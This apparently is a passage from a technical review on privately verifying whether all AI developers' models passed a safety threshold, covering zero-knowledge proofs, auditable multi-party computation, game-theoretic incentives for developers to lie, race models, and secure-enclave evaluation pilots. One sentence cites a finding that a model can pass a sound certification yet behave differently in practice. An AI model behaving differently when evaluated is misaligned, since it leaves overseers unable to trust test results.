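The proof in step 1 must not reveal the flag. D therefore proves that either its flag is 0 and its score is at least 80, or its flag is 1 and its score is below 80, without showing which. This stops D from hiding a failure and stops a developer with a passing score from objecting. Developers could attach the same proof to each vote in a self-tallying veto, where anyone can already multiply the posted numbers and check the verdict.

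*Publicly Auditable MPC-as-a-Service with succinct verification and universal setup* (Kanjalkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes auditability as a form of graceful degradation. If more parties are corrupt than the protocol can tolerate, the inputs are no longer secret, but either the result is still correct or the audit fails. This protects outsiders because four colluding developers, who could share their scores with each other anyway, still could not get a forged "yes" past the audit.

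In the version by Baum and colleagues, the auditor has to go through the whole transcript, so the auditor's work grows with the size of the calculation. Once the preparations are complete, the parties do about twice as much work as in plain SPDZ. Neither workload matters for four flags, but both could matter in a large calculation, such as one that combines hundreds of tests. Later systems replace the transcript with a short proof. In the design by Kanjalkar and colleagues, the participants post commitments and send shares of their inputs to a group of servers, which compute the result and post it with a proof. For an auction with 125 bidders and 32 servers, an auditor could check the proof in about 50 milliseconds.

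### One proof made jointly

The author of an ordinary zero-knowledge proof knows the whole secret, but none of the developers knows all four scores. Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, solve this problem by running the program that writes the proof as an MPC. (A zk-SNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) The developers would proceed as follows:

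1. They take the four signed commitments from the board and agree on the statement they will prove, which is that the announced verdict is correct for the scores in these commitments.
2. They translate the statement into a system of equations in which the scores and the random numbers are unknowns.
3. Each developer splits its own secrets into shares, and together they compute shares of the proof.
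4. They combine these shares into one short proof and post it with the verdict.

Anyone can check the proof against the four commitments without learning who failed. In *Collaborative CP-NIZKs*, Alghazwi and Bontekoe (2024) develop joint proofs of a type designed to refer directly to committed values.

Writing a zk-SNARK is typically thousands of times slower than checking the statement directly, and MPC can slow a calculation down by a similar factor. Simply writing the proof under MPC could therefore be millions of times slower than a direct check. Ozdemir and Boneh avoid most of this slowdown because the heaviest steps are sums of secret numbers with public weights, which each party can compute on its own shares without sending messages. For large statements and over a fast connection, three parties with an honest majority took about as long as one party writing the proof alone. Protecting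 against a dishonest majority roughly doubled the time. These measurements exclude preparation, such as making Beaver triples.

One of Ozdemir and Boneh's examples resembles a threshold for the average score. A borrower has accounts at several banks, and the banks jointly prove to a lender that the borrower's assets exceed the debts by at least a certain amount. Ozdemir and Boneh estimate that three banks could prove this for about 2,900 transactions in 165 seconds. Each transaction takes about 364 equations, so the whole proof takes about a million. If a score takes about as many equations as a transaction, four scores need only about 1,500.

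The proof shows that whoever produced it knew four suitable scores, but not how many parties were involved. One company that held all the secrets could have produced it alone. Outsiders therefore need the evaluators' signatures to connect each commitment with a separate developer.

Signed commitments also stop D from entering a false pass to find out whether its rivals passed, a kind of probing that Ozdemir and Boneh warn about. If every input has to match a signed commitment, a false score makes the proof fail whatever the others scored, so D learns nothing about their results. The developers have to check the match before they open the verdict, or D will learn whether its rivals passed before the false score is caught.

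The joint proofs that Ozdemir and Boneh implemented need a trusted setup. Someone generates public parameters from a secret number and must then delete the number, because anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. If only the four developers ran the setup, outsiders would have no more reason to trust the proof than an invented transcript. In two of the three implemented systems, anyone can add their own randomness to the parameters, which are safe if at least one contributor deletes the randomness they added. A regulator and a critic of the industry could both contribute. The same parameters also work for later statements, whereas some older systems need a new setup whenever someone fixes a bug in the program.

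| | Separate range proofs | Auditable MPC with a transcript | Jointly produced proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders learn from a "no" | Which developers failed | Only the verdict | Only the verdict |
| Who must be online together | Nobody | All developers, or servers that hold their shares | The same, and they stay online to write the proof |
| What an outsider checks | One signature and one proof per developer | The signatures and the whole transcript | The signatures and one short proof |
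| What the proof depends on | The discrete logarithm problem is hard | The same | Usually further assumptions and a trusted setup |
| If one developer refuses to take part | The others' proofs remain valid | The others have to start again without it | The others have to start again without it |

Auditing the transcript seems the better way to get a "no" that outsiders can check when there are four developers and a public bar. The calculation is so small that a short proof saves little, and auditing avoids the trusted setup. A joint proof makes more sense when the calculation is large or when many people will want to check it.

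Both methods hide which developers missed the threshold, but if an audit fails, outsiders may also be unable to tell who cheated. *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation* (Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues, 2022) aims for protocols that let everyone identify a malicious party and prevent that party from forcing the others to start again.

### Opening a commitment in a dispute

Suppose the board shows a "yes", and a year later a former employee claims that D really scored 79. A court can order D to open its commitment by handing over its score and the random number u. The court then recomputes the commitment and compares it with the one on the board. Only the court needs to see the score, and the other three commitments stay closed.

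For disputes about hospital statistics, Ozdemir and Boneh suggest that investigators ask the hospitals to open their commitments and penalise any that committed to false data. Refusing to open a commitment could carry a similar penalty. The developers' agreement would also need to penalise refusal, since D could otherwise claim to have lost u. It would also help if the evaluator kept a copy of u.

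The court may not need the exact score. If it only needs to know whether D was also above a stricter bar of 85, D can answer with a new range proof on the old commitment. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) considers such proofs for legal situations where people or firms would otherwise have to reveal sensitive information to have a claim verified.

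Opening the commitment shows which score the evaluator signed, but the evaluator may have signed a false one. To check, the court needs the test records. The evaluator can commit to these in advance with a Merkle commitment, a single hash that covers a long list and lets its owner open one entry at a time. If the list contains the model's answers and grades for all 400 test items, the court can pick 20 at random and grade them again without seeing the rest.

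Such a spot check catches large frauds better than small ones. If D's model passed 280 items and the evaluator changed 40 grades to reach the required 320, a sample of 20 would include at least one changed grade about 88% of the time. If the model passed 316 and the evaluator changed four grades, the chance would be 19%. In a dispute about a narrow pass, the court would have to regrade most or all of the test.

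Old commitments also become weaker evidence if someone builds a large quantum computer. A Pedersen commitment by itself hides the score permanently, but it binds D to that score only while the discrete logarithm problem remains hard. Once that problem can be solved, D could open a commitment to 79 as 91. If the parties expect disputes decades later, their agreement should require the evaluators to keep their own records.

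### What outsiders still take on trust

All three methods start from the evaluators' signatures. Gopalakrishna calls the problem behind this the source-integrity gap: a proof concerns the committed value and cannot show that this value matches the original record. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, make a similar point about programs that fetch data from a website. A system can guarantee that the data came from that site, but not that the site was right. Outsiders who have checked every signature and proof must therefore still trust that:

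- The test is valid. A perfect proof that four models scored at least 80 is of little use if unsafe models can also score 80. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that a model can pass a cryptographically sound certification and still behave quite differently in practice.
- The evaluator is honest and competent. A developer might bribe an evaluator, or a thief might steal its signing key. Requiring signatures from two independent evaluators would make both harder, but another organisation would then know the score.
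- The tested model is the one in use. D could submit a cautious model for testing and offer its customers another. The evaluator can sign a hash of the model's files, but customers who use the model over the internet never see those files. Attestation and proofs that a particular model produced a score can help with this.
- The developer has not left out another model. No proof about the commitments on the board can show that nothing is missing from it. In the hospital example, patients can check that their own treatment appears in the committed list. Customers could similarly look for the model they use, but no customer would notice the absence of a model that a developer uses only internally.

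## Game-theoretic models: incentives to lie, and effects on the race

A protocol hides a developer's input but does not ensure that it is true. Game theorists have modelled how a developer's expected gain affects how hard it would try to cheat, and how learning about its rivals affects its behaviour after the verdict. Their results follow from stated assumptions, and nobody is known to have tested any of these models on AI developers.

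### Why a developer that failed would enter a pass

*Non-cooperative computation* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 2005) considers parties who each hold one input to a function. Each party reports its input to a trusted centre, truthfully or not, and the centre announces the result to everyone. The model assumes the centre is perfectly trustworthy, so it leaves out cryptographic failure. Each party wants to know the correct result and also wants the others to get it wrong, but the second wish never outweighs the first. Biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome might have these preferences, because each needs the whole sequence to publish but would rather be the sole author.

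A function is non-cooperatively computable if honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by lying while the others tell the truth and believe the announcement. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that a yes-or-no function of yes-or-no inputs lacks this property in exactly two cases. In the first, changing one party's input always flips the result, as when the function computes whether the number of passes is even. That party can enter the opposite of its true input, then privately reverse the announced answer to recover the right one, while everyone else believes the wrong one. In the second, one party's input can affect the result, and one of the values it can enter settles the result whatever the others enter.

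The joint verdict belongs to the second case. It is an AND, so a single failure makes it "no", and D knows this is the true verdict before the protocol starts. As the discussion of leakage showed, D can enter a pass to find out whether all its rivals passed. If they did, the centre announces "yes" and they wrongly believe that D passed too. D loses nothing by lying, since an honest D would have learned nothing from the verdict.

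By contrast, if A passed but entered a failure, the verdict would be "no" regardless of its rivals' results, so A would not find out whether they had passed. But if every developer that fails enters a pass, the verdict is always "yes" and nobody, including those that lied, learns anything from it.

Under a three-of-four rule, a developer can no longer lie and still be sure of learning the true answer. Suppose D fails but enters a pass, and the announced answer is "yes". The true answer is "yes" only if all three rivals passed, but the announcement would be the same if only two had, so D cannot tell whether it is true. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that the same holds for numbers, since parties can honestly compute the k-th highest of n inputs unless it is the highest or the lowest. A published count or average does invite lies, because a developer can enter a false number and then correct the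 result for its own error.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also show that small payments can remove the incentive to lie when the verdict is an AND. The centre would pay any developer that reports a failure. D, which failed, then has a reason to be honest. A, which passed, could collect the money only by falsely reporting a failure, and would then have to guess the true verdict. If each of A's three rivals fails with a probability of 20%, A's best guess would be wrong 48.8% of the time, so A stays honest as long as the payment is worth less than 48.8% of what the correct answer is worth to it. However, a reward for failing a safety test would be hard to defend in public, and the payment would reveal which developer failed unless it was also kept secret.

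All this depends on what the parties want. McGrew, Porter and Shoham add two more wishes, to keep one's own input private and to learn the inputs of others, and find that the 24 possible orders of priority reduce to four cases. None of these wishes concerns what happens after the announcement, but D's strongest motive is probably that a "yes" would let it release its model. D would still have that motive under a three-of-four rule. The result for AND therefore understates the problem, because it assumes developers who want only information, and even they would have a reason to lie. However, a "no" that makes everyone wait hurts D less than a rule that stops D alone, because its rivals cannot use the delay to pull ahead.

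Halpern and Teague study parties who withhold messages. They assume that each party wants the result and, secondarily, wants as few others as possible to get it. No procedure with a fixed running time then works. Nobody has a reason to send a share in the last round, and once everybody expects that, nobody has a reason to send one in the round before. A randomised procedure can work, because a party that does not know which round is the last cannot tell when it can safely withhold its share.

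### When others can detect a false pass

A large enough fine can deter D from lying. Suppose a "yes" is worth $100 million to D, and D loses that gain and pays a fine if an inspection catches its false pass. The lie helps D only if all three rivals also enter a pass. If each rival has an 80% chance of passing and reports honestly, the probability of this is 0.8³, or about 51%. With a 10% chance of detection, D's expected gain from lying, before the fine, is 0.9 × 0.512 × $100 million, or about $46 million. D would pay the fine only 10% of the time, so the fine must exceed about $461 million to deter D.

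If D expects its rivals to lie whenever they fail, its own false pass always produces a "yes", and the fine has to be almost twice as high.

| Chance of detection | Fine that deters D if its rivals are honest | Fine that deters D if its rivals lie when they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $461 million | $900 million |
| 50% | $51 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $6 million | $11 million |

If the fine falls between the two amounts in a row of the table, developers will be honest if they expect honesty from one another and will lie otherwise. An early scandal could therefore leave developers lying under a fine that would have kept them honest without it. The table also suggests that better inspection deters lying more than a larger fine, which a court might reduce or never impose. Technical checks that a score came from a real test would raise the chance of detection.

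Detection also has to be quick. If D's false pass is discovered after D has sold the model for a year, D has already made much of its gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyzes verified restraint between two countries, accounts for the resources that quick detection requires. It leaves out the security risks of transparency, which a private verdict is meant to reduce, so it cannot be used to estimate how much the privacy is worth.

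### Races with more and less information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how information about rivals affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

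A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. With an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The formulas below are for two teams, and the percentages assume that µ is 1.5.

| What the teams know | Safety level, up to a maximum of 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | µ / (2 × enmity) | 25% | 0% |
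| Their own capability (private information) | Own capability / (1 + enmity) | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities (public information) | For the leader, its lead / enmity | 52% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger grows as the teams learn more about themselves and each other. The first row, where teams don't know their own abilities, supports this, but a joint verdict could not put developers in that position because they already know a good deal about their abilities. The difference in danger between private and public information is small, and which is more dangerous depends on enmity. With private information, weak teams take the largest risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. With public information, even a strong leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind.

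In this model the faster team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Two states race, and the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

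Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the game for the same three levels of information. If the states do not know their own capabilities, both choose the same safety level. With private information, more capable states choose more safety because they expect to win. With public information, states that are close in capability cut safety to get ahead, while states that are far apart compete less.

The second effect outweighs the first only in decisive races. With an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier above that. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one, which gives a risk of about 49% for these values whether information is public or private. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high in established ones or near the end of a race. Developers who believe that more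 computing power reliably produces progress would see their own race as decisive, in which case the model implies that keeping capabilities secret is safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Credible information might have prevented some of that race. The Sputnik launch was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it made the United States speed up its own satellite programme. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they do not test it. In addition, the main danger in the missile race was war, whereas the model is about accidents with a new technology.

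Several other results depend on the models' assumptions. Capability is fixed in both models, so a team that learns it is behind can respond only by cutting safety, although a real company could also raise money or hire. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser run risky tests too, the states invest less in safety because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. This version is closer to AI development, where several companies release powerful models.

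The effect of adding competitors depends on the model. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it can reduce the risk if information is private and capability matters a great deal. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety, and splitting the industry among more firms increases the risk.

### Where a one-bit verdict falls

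A joint verdict gives away an amount of information much closer to that of the private setting than the public one. It carries at most one bit, while three rivals' scores on a scale from 0 to 100 can carry about 20. But the race models concern what teams know about capability, and the verdict is about safety. The verdict reveals capability only if the two are related, as they are in the private setting, where stronger teams choose more safety.

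In a small extension of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, learning that both teams meet the threshold could lead them to reduce safety. Take two teams with private information, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability (µ) of 1.5. Each sets its safety at half its capability, so a team needs a capability of at least 1 to meet a safety threshold of 0.5. If both pass, they learn that they are in the top third of the capability range and therefore close rivals. Suppose they did not foresee this and can now change their precautions. In the equilibrium for this narrower range, each team sets its safety at half the amount by which its capability exceeds 1, and the winner's average safety level falls from 0.67 to 0.17.

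A "no" has the opposite effect on a team that passed. The team learns that its rival is weaker, which lets the team be more careful.

If the agreement requires both teams to keep meeting the threshold after the test, neither can make these cuts, and the winner's safety level stays at 0.5 or above. Revealing that both teams passed is therefore dangerous if they can reduce their precautions afterwards, but useful if they must continue to meet the threshold. An agreement would have to require a new test whenever a developer changes its model or safeguards. A conditional pledge could have the same effect if it committed developers to keeping their precautions in place, not just to passing once.

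### Whether "nobody is far ahead" calms a race

Under the Responsible Pioneer Protocol, each laboratory would learn whether a rival's capability exceeds its own by more than a set margin. The argument for sharing this is that developers hurry when they fear a rival whose progress they can't see. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this uncertainty pushes a developer to deploy early, but the leader can put safety first if reliable monitoring confirms that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time.

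That leader, however, has learned that its rival is far behind. "Nobody is far ahead of you" is a weaker message, because a rival could still be level. In the earlier example, C had a capability of 55 and learned that no rival was more than 10% ahead. Suppose C had thought each of its three rivals equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The message raises C's estimate of the chance that it is leading from 17% to 75%, and of the chance that at least one rival is within 10% of it from 30% to 45%. So although C has less reason to fear defeat, it has more reason to expect a close race, which is dangerous in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues if the race is decisive.

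D, at 50, learned that someone was more than 10% ahead. With the same starting beliefs, D would already have thought this 83% likely, so the message should not change its behaviour much. The message would surprise a developer more if it had believed it was level with the leaders.

A laggard might also give up. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard that is weak, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the many states that could build nuclear weapons but joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those states knew how far behind they were. D knows only that the gap is more than 10%, so it can't tell whether the gap is too large to close or whether cutting a few safeguards would close it.

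Other models suggest that news about rivals' positions matters less than what those rivals will do. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. The study also finds that in a crowded market firms race even when reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, has a negative expected value. Staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe that another firm caused. Knowing that nobody is far ahead would not remove that reason to race, but a binding agreement might.

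In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion for two countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. Their model gives both countries the same information, so it cannot show what disclosure would do. Cooperation becomes more stable when the countries believe that the risks of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first, and they call for coordination based on common knowledge of the risks. A published "no" would supply a little of that knowledge, because every developer would learn at the same moment that at least one leading model had missed the threshold, and would know that its rivals had learned it too. A message about who is ahead contains no evidence of danger and may only remind the recipients that they are in a race.

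## Prototypes and pilots: tying a score to a test that was really run

Evidence that a developer ran the test would make a false pass easier to detect. This evidence can come from an enclave that runs the test, from a cryptographic proof of the model's calculations, or from human evaluators who work inside the company. Researchers have tried all three, but no known trial used its result in a joint verdict on whether all developers met the threshold, and each enclave trial tested only one developer's model.

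### Secret questions for a secret model

D will not want to give its model to an outsider, because the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are among the most valuable things it owns. The evaluator also has good reason to keep its questions from D, since D might train on them, even by accident, and questions about weapons or cyberattacks can be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs some information that the other wants to keep private.

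Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers, which keeps the model private but reveals the test to the developer. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, doubt that contracts prevent every accidental leak. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. If A's model had seen some of the questions in training and B's had not, A's 91 and B's 84 would not be comparable.

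### How an enclave runs the test

An enclave can bring the model and the questions together without showing either to the other side. Following the mechanism that Trask and colleagues describe, D's test would go like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
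2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the list of hashes together with a new public key that the enclave has just created. This signed list is the attestation.
3. D and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the programs they have approved. Each also supplies a random number that the attestation must contain, which shows that it is fresh.
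4. If everything matches, D encrypts its model with the enclave's new key and the evaluator encrypts its questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program asks the questions, grades the answers and compares the score with 80.
6. The enclave releases the agreed output and shuts down. The chip then destroys the key that encrypted the enclave's memory.

For the joint protocol, the output could be a signed commitment to D's failure flag, with the hashes of the model and the test. D would get the random number that opens the commitment, and nobody else would learn whether D had passed. If D entered a different flag, the proof attached to its input would fail.

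A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. The participants therefore need source code that always compiles to the same file. Anyone can then read the code, compile it and compare the hashes, so one honest person who checks is enough to expose a substituted program.

D may also want to hide the software that runs its model. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data out of the enclave. D's secrets lie in how it combines these operations, so the evaluator can approve the code without learning them.

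The participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer and, as Allen and colleagues point out, the cloud company to protect the machine physically. Nobody has settled how much of this trust is justified. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

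*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and Anthropic. Neither AISI nor Anthropic risked anything confidential, because the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's questions.

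A researcher wrote the test program using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations reviewed and approved the program, and an enclave in Microsoft's cloud ran it on an NVIDIA H100, a chip for AI calculations. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Nearly all of that time went on getting people to agree, while moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

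The trial gives little evidence about whether companies would trust an enclave with real secrets. For instance, the researcher could see the model's internal design, which a developer would not normally accept. OpenMined itself writes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed the central milestone of having two organisations protect their actual confidential assets.

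### What an enclave costs, and what it does to the score

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a system that also publishes the result (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log. When customers later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash does not match the one in the log. Customers can therefore confirm that an answer came from the tested model.

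The prototype used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and 500 prompts from each of three public tests. The enclave ran on ordinary processors without AI chips and had limited memory, so the researchers compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits. The table compares the compressed model in the enclave with the same compressed model on similar processors without an enclave, and with an uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

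| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor. The paper's abstract lists the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by these measurements 21.7 is the figure for the ordinary processor, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. Even so, writing 400 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 12 hours and cost less than $5.

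Enclaves that include a GPU avoid most of this penalty. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7% for a Llama model of the same size and almost zero for one with 70 billion weights. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop developers from testing in enclaves, although a developer that also served its customers from enclaves would have to convert much more of its hardware.

The accuracy figures matter more for a joint verdict. If the threshold on the knowledge test had been 55%, the model would have passed on the GPU and failed in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could process at once. Even the compressed model's results ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% over three set-ups, because it generates text partly at random. An agreement would have to fix these settings, as well as the questions, for all four developers.

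Checking that customers get the tested model is also difficult. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators measuring the most a model can do need a version without safeguards, while customers get a version with them. The two versions have different hashes. The prototype offers a possible solution, because the enclave itself compressed the model and signed a statement linking the original to the compressed version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the same step could cover further training, so an enclave could also attest that the public version came from the tested one.

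### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the usual situation to an exam in which the student may have seen the questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Two organisations tested it separately in an enclave on Google's cloud:

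- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

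The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies. AVERI's staff decrypted the replies and graded them outside the enclave, so the enclave released far more than a pass or a fail. This arrangement could still support a joint verdict, but AVERI would know the score and have to sign the result itself.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, but they describe the gaps in the protection. The plan was to run the model using only open-source components, but this proved too difficult, so AVERI accepted some Google code that it could not inspect. Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing more than the method requires in principle.

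The pilot used a single H100. Its paper gives a computing overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot. As in the 2024 trial, legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing. The largest models need clusters of many chips, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

### A language model as the examiner

Many developers' thresholds are qualitative, and a simple program cannot judge whether a written safety plan is adequate. Another prototype from 2026 puts an open-source language model inside the enclave to make such judgements. The two sides first sign a list of the inputs, every step of the calculation and the permitted outputs. Some steps are ordinary code and others are instructions to the language model, and the enclave runs only what both sides have signed.

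The last step can be a short program that releases only a yes or a no, so at most one bit leaves the enclave per run, whatever the language model writes beforehand.

Language models make mistakes, so the prototype includes appeals. Suppose the examiner fails D because it mistakes a project's internal name for the name of a toxin. D can correct the data and ask for another run, or propose a second question whose answer would clear up the mistake. Both happen inside the enclave under signed instructions. A public log records successful and rejected appeals, so others can see if someone keeps making small changes until they get a favourable answer.

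Only a developer that had failed would appeal, so in a joint verdict this public log would identify developers that had failed. The four developers would have to finish all appeals before their enclaves signed the flags, and only the evaluator should see the log until then.

The prototype runs complete examples in a real enclave, but its makers say it is not secure. Anyone can log in as both parties, and nobody with a motive to break the system has tried. It demonstrates the procedure but gives no evidence yet that competing companies would accept a language model's judgement.

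### Adding three more developers

Each of these trials had one model and one evaluator. For a joint verdict, each of the four developers could have its own enclave. The four attestations should show different hashes for the models but the same hash for the questions and the grading program. An outsider can check this quickly, and the matching hash would meet the requirement that all developers take the same test in the same way.

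The enclaves could then send the results to a fifth enclave, which would output the verdict. Trask and colleagues describe using an enclave this way for Yao's two millionaires. This approach is simpler than MPC, but a failure of the fifth enclave's protection would expose all four results. If the developers feed their signed flags into the flag protocol instead, a failure at one enclave exposes only one developer's result.

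Agreement would take longer, because all four developers and the evaluator have to approve the grading program. Each developer also runs its model with its own software, which affects the score, so its rivals will want to know what that software does. If every developer reviews the other three's software, that makes 12 reviews, whereas in 2024 two organisations approved a single program.

Developers would probably also disagree about whose cloud to use. In the Google pilot, one company owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. AVERI could accept that, but a rival of Google might not. If each developer used its own cloud partner instead, the attestations would come from different types of chip, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that there are no common standards for verifying such attestations. It also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations of such enclaves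 and systems ready for everyday use, although Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to close it.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that sceptics can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since breaking the security of any one chip could expose the model and the questions. Developers that worry more about theft than about false scores would probably refuse.

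When several developers take the same secret test, they should all submit the hashes of their models before the first run begins, and the evaluator should keep the questions secret until the last run ends. Whoever launches an enclave can switch it off, so it would be better for the evaluator to launch all four.

### Proving the calculation itself

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust a chip. D commits to its weights, answers the evaluator's questions, and proves that the committed model gives exactly these answers. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights.

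The difficulty is the size of the calculation. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a system that proves every step of a language model's work, though without hiding the weights. It works roughly as follows:

1. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly from one machine to another. Solberg converts the model to whole numbers, which give the same result everywhere.
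2. The prover commits to the weights and to the intermediate results. For a text of 16,384 tokens, this comes to about 600 billion numbers.
3. Most of the work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. The verifier does not repeat these multiplications but checks random combinations of the entries, which a wrong result would almost certainly fail.
4. For steps such as rounding, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

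The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion, because small numbers are fast to work with. Every total has to stay below that prime, or a wrong calculation could look right, as happened when C entered 100 in the flag protocol.

The proof also covers the random sampling of words in a model's answers, which is determined by a number that the developer did not pick.

The largest model in these sources is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for any one token. Anthropic's system FlashProve handles it, according to Solberg, who has a competing system. The figures for the older system zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The three measurements used different hardware and text lengths, so they are only roughly comparable.

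| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 7 billion | 32 billion | 400.7 billion |
| Time to make a proof | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Size of the proof | 0.2 megabytes | 141 megabytes | 19 megabytes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Sable would need about ten hours on one GPU for a test of 400 questions with 4,096 tokens each. At Solberg's figure of 6.4 cents per proof, the whole test would cost about $26. This is affordable, but Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs, or 50 rounds of a 400-question test, would reveal secret weights.

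FlashProve hides the weights but normally proves only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a text. That would be enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers. A test of 400 questions that each filled the 1,024 tokens would take about an hour. For longer replies, FlashProve has an optional check that covers every token but applies a looser standard. Its commitment to the weights can be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that has no such limit and proves a sample of the model's multiplications.

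A faster method checks only a small sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the verifier needs 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. But the prover has to reveal the weights used in the sample, which makes the method less suitable for secret models.

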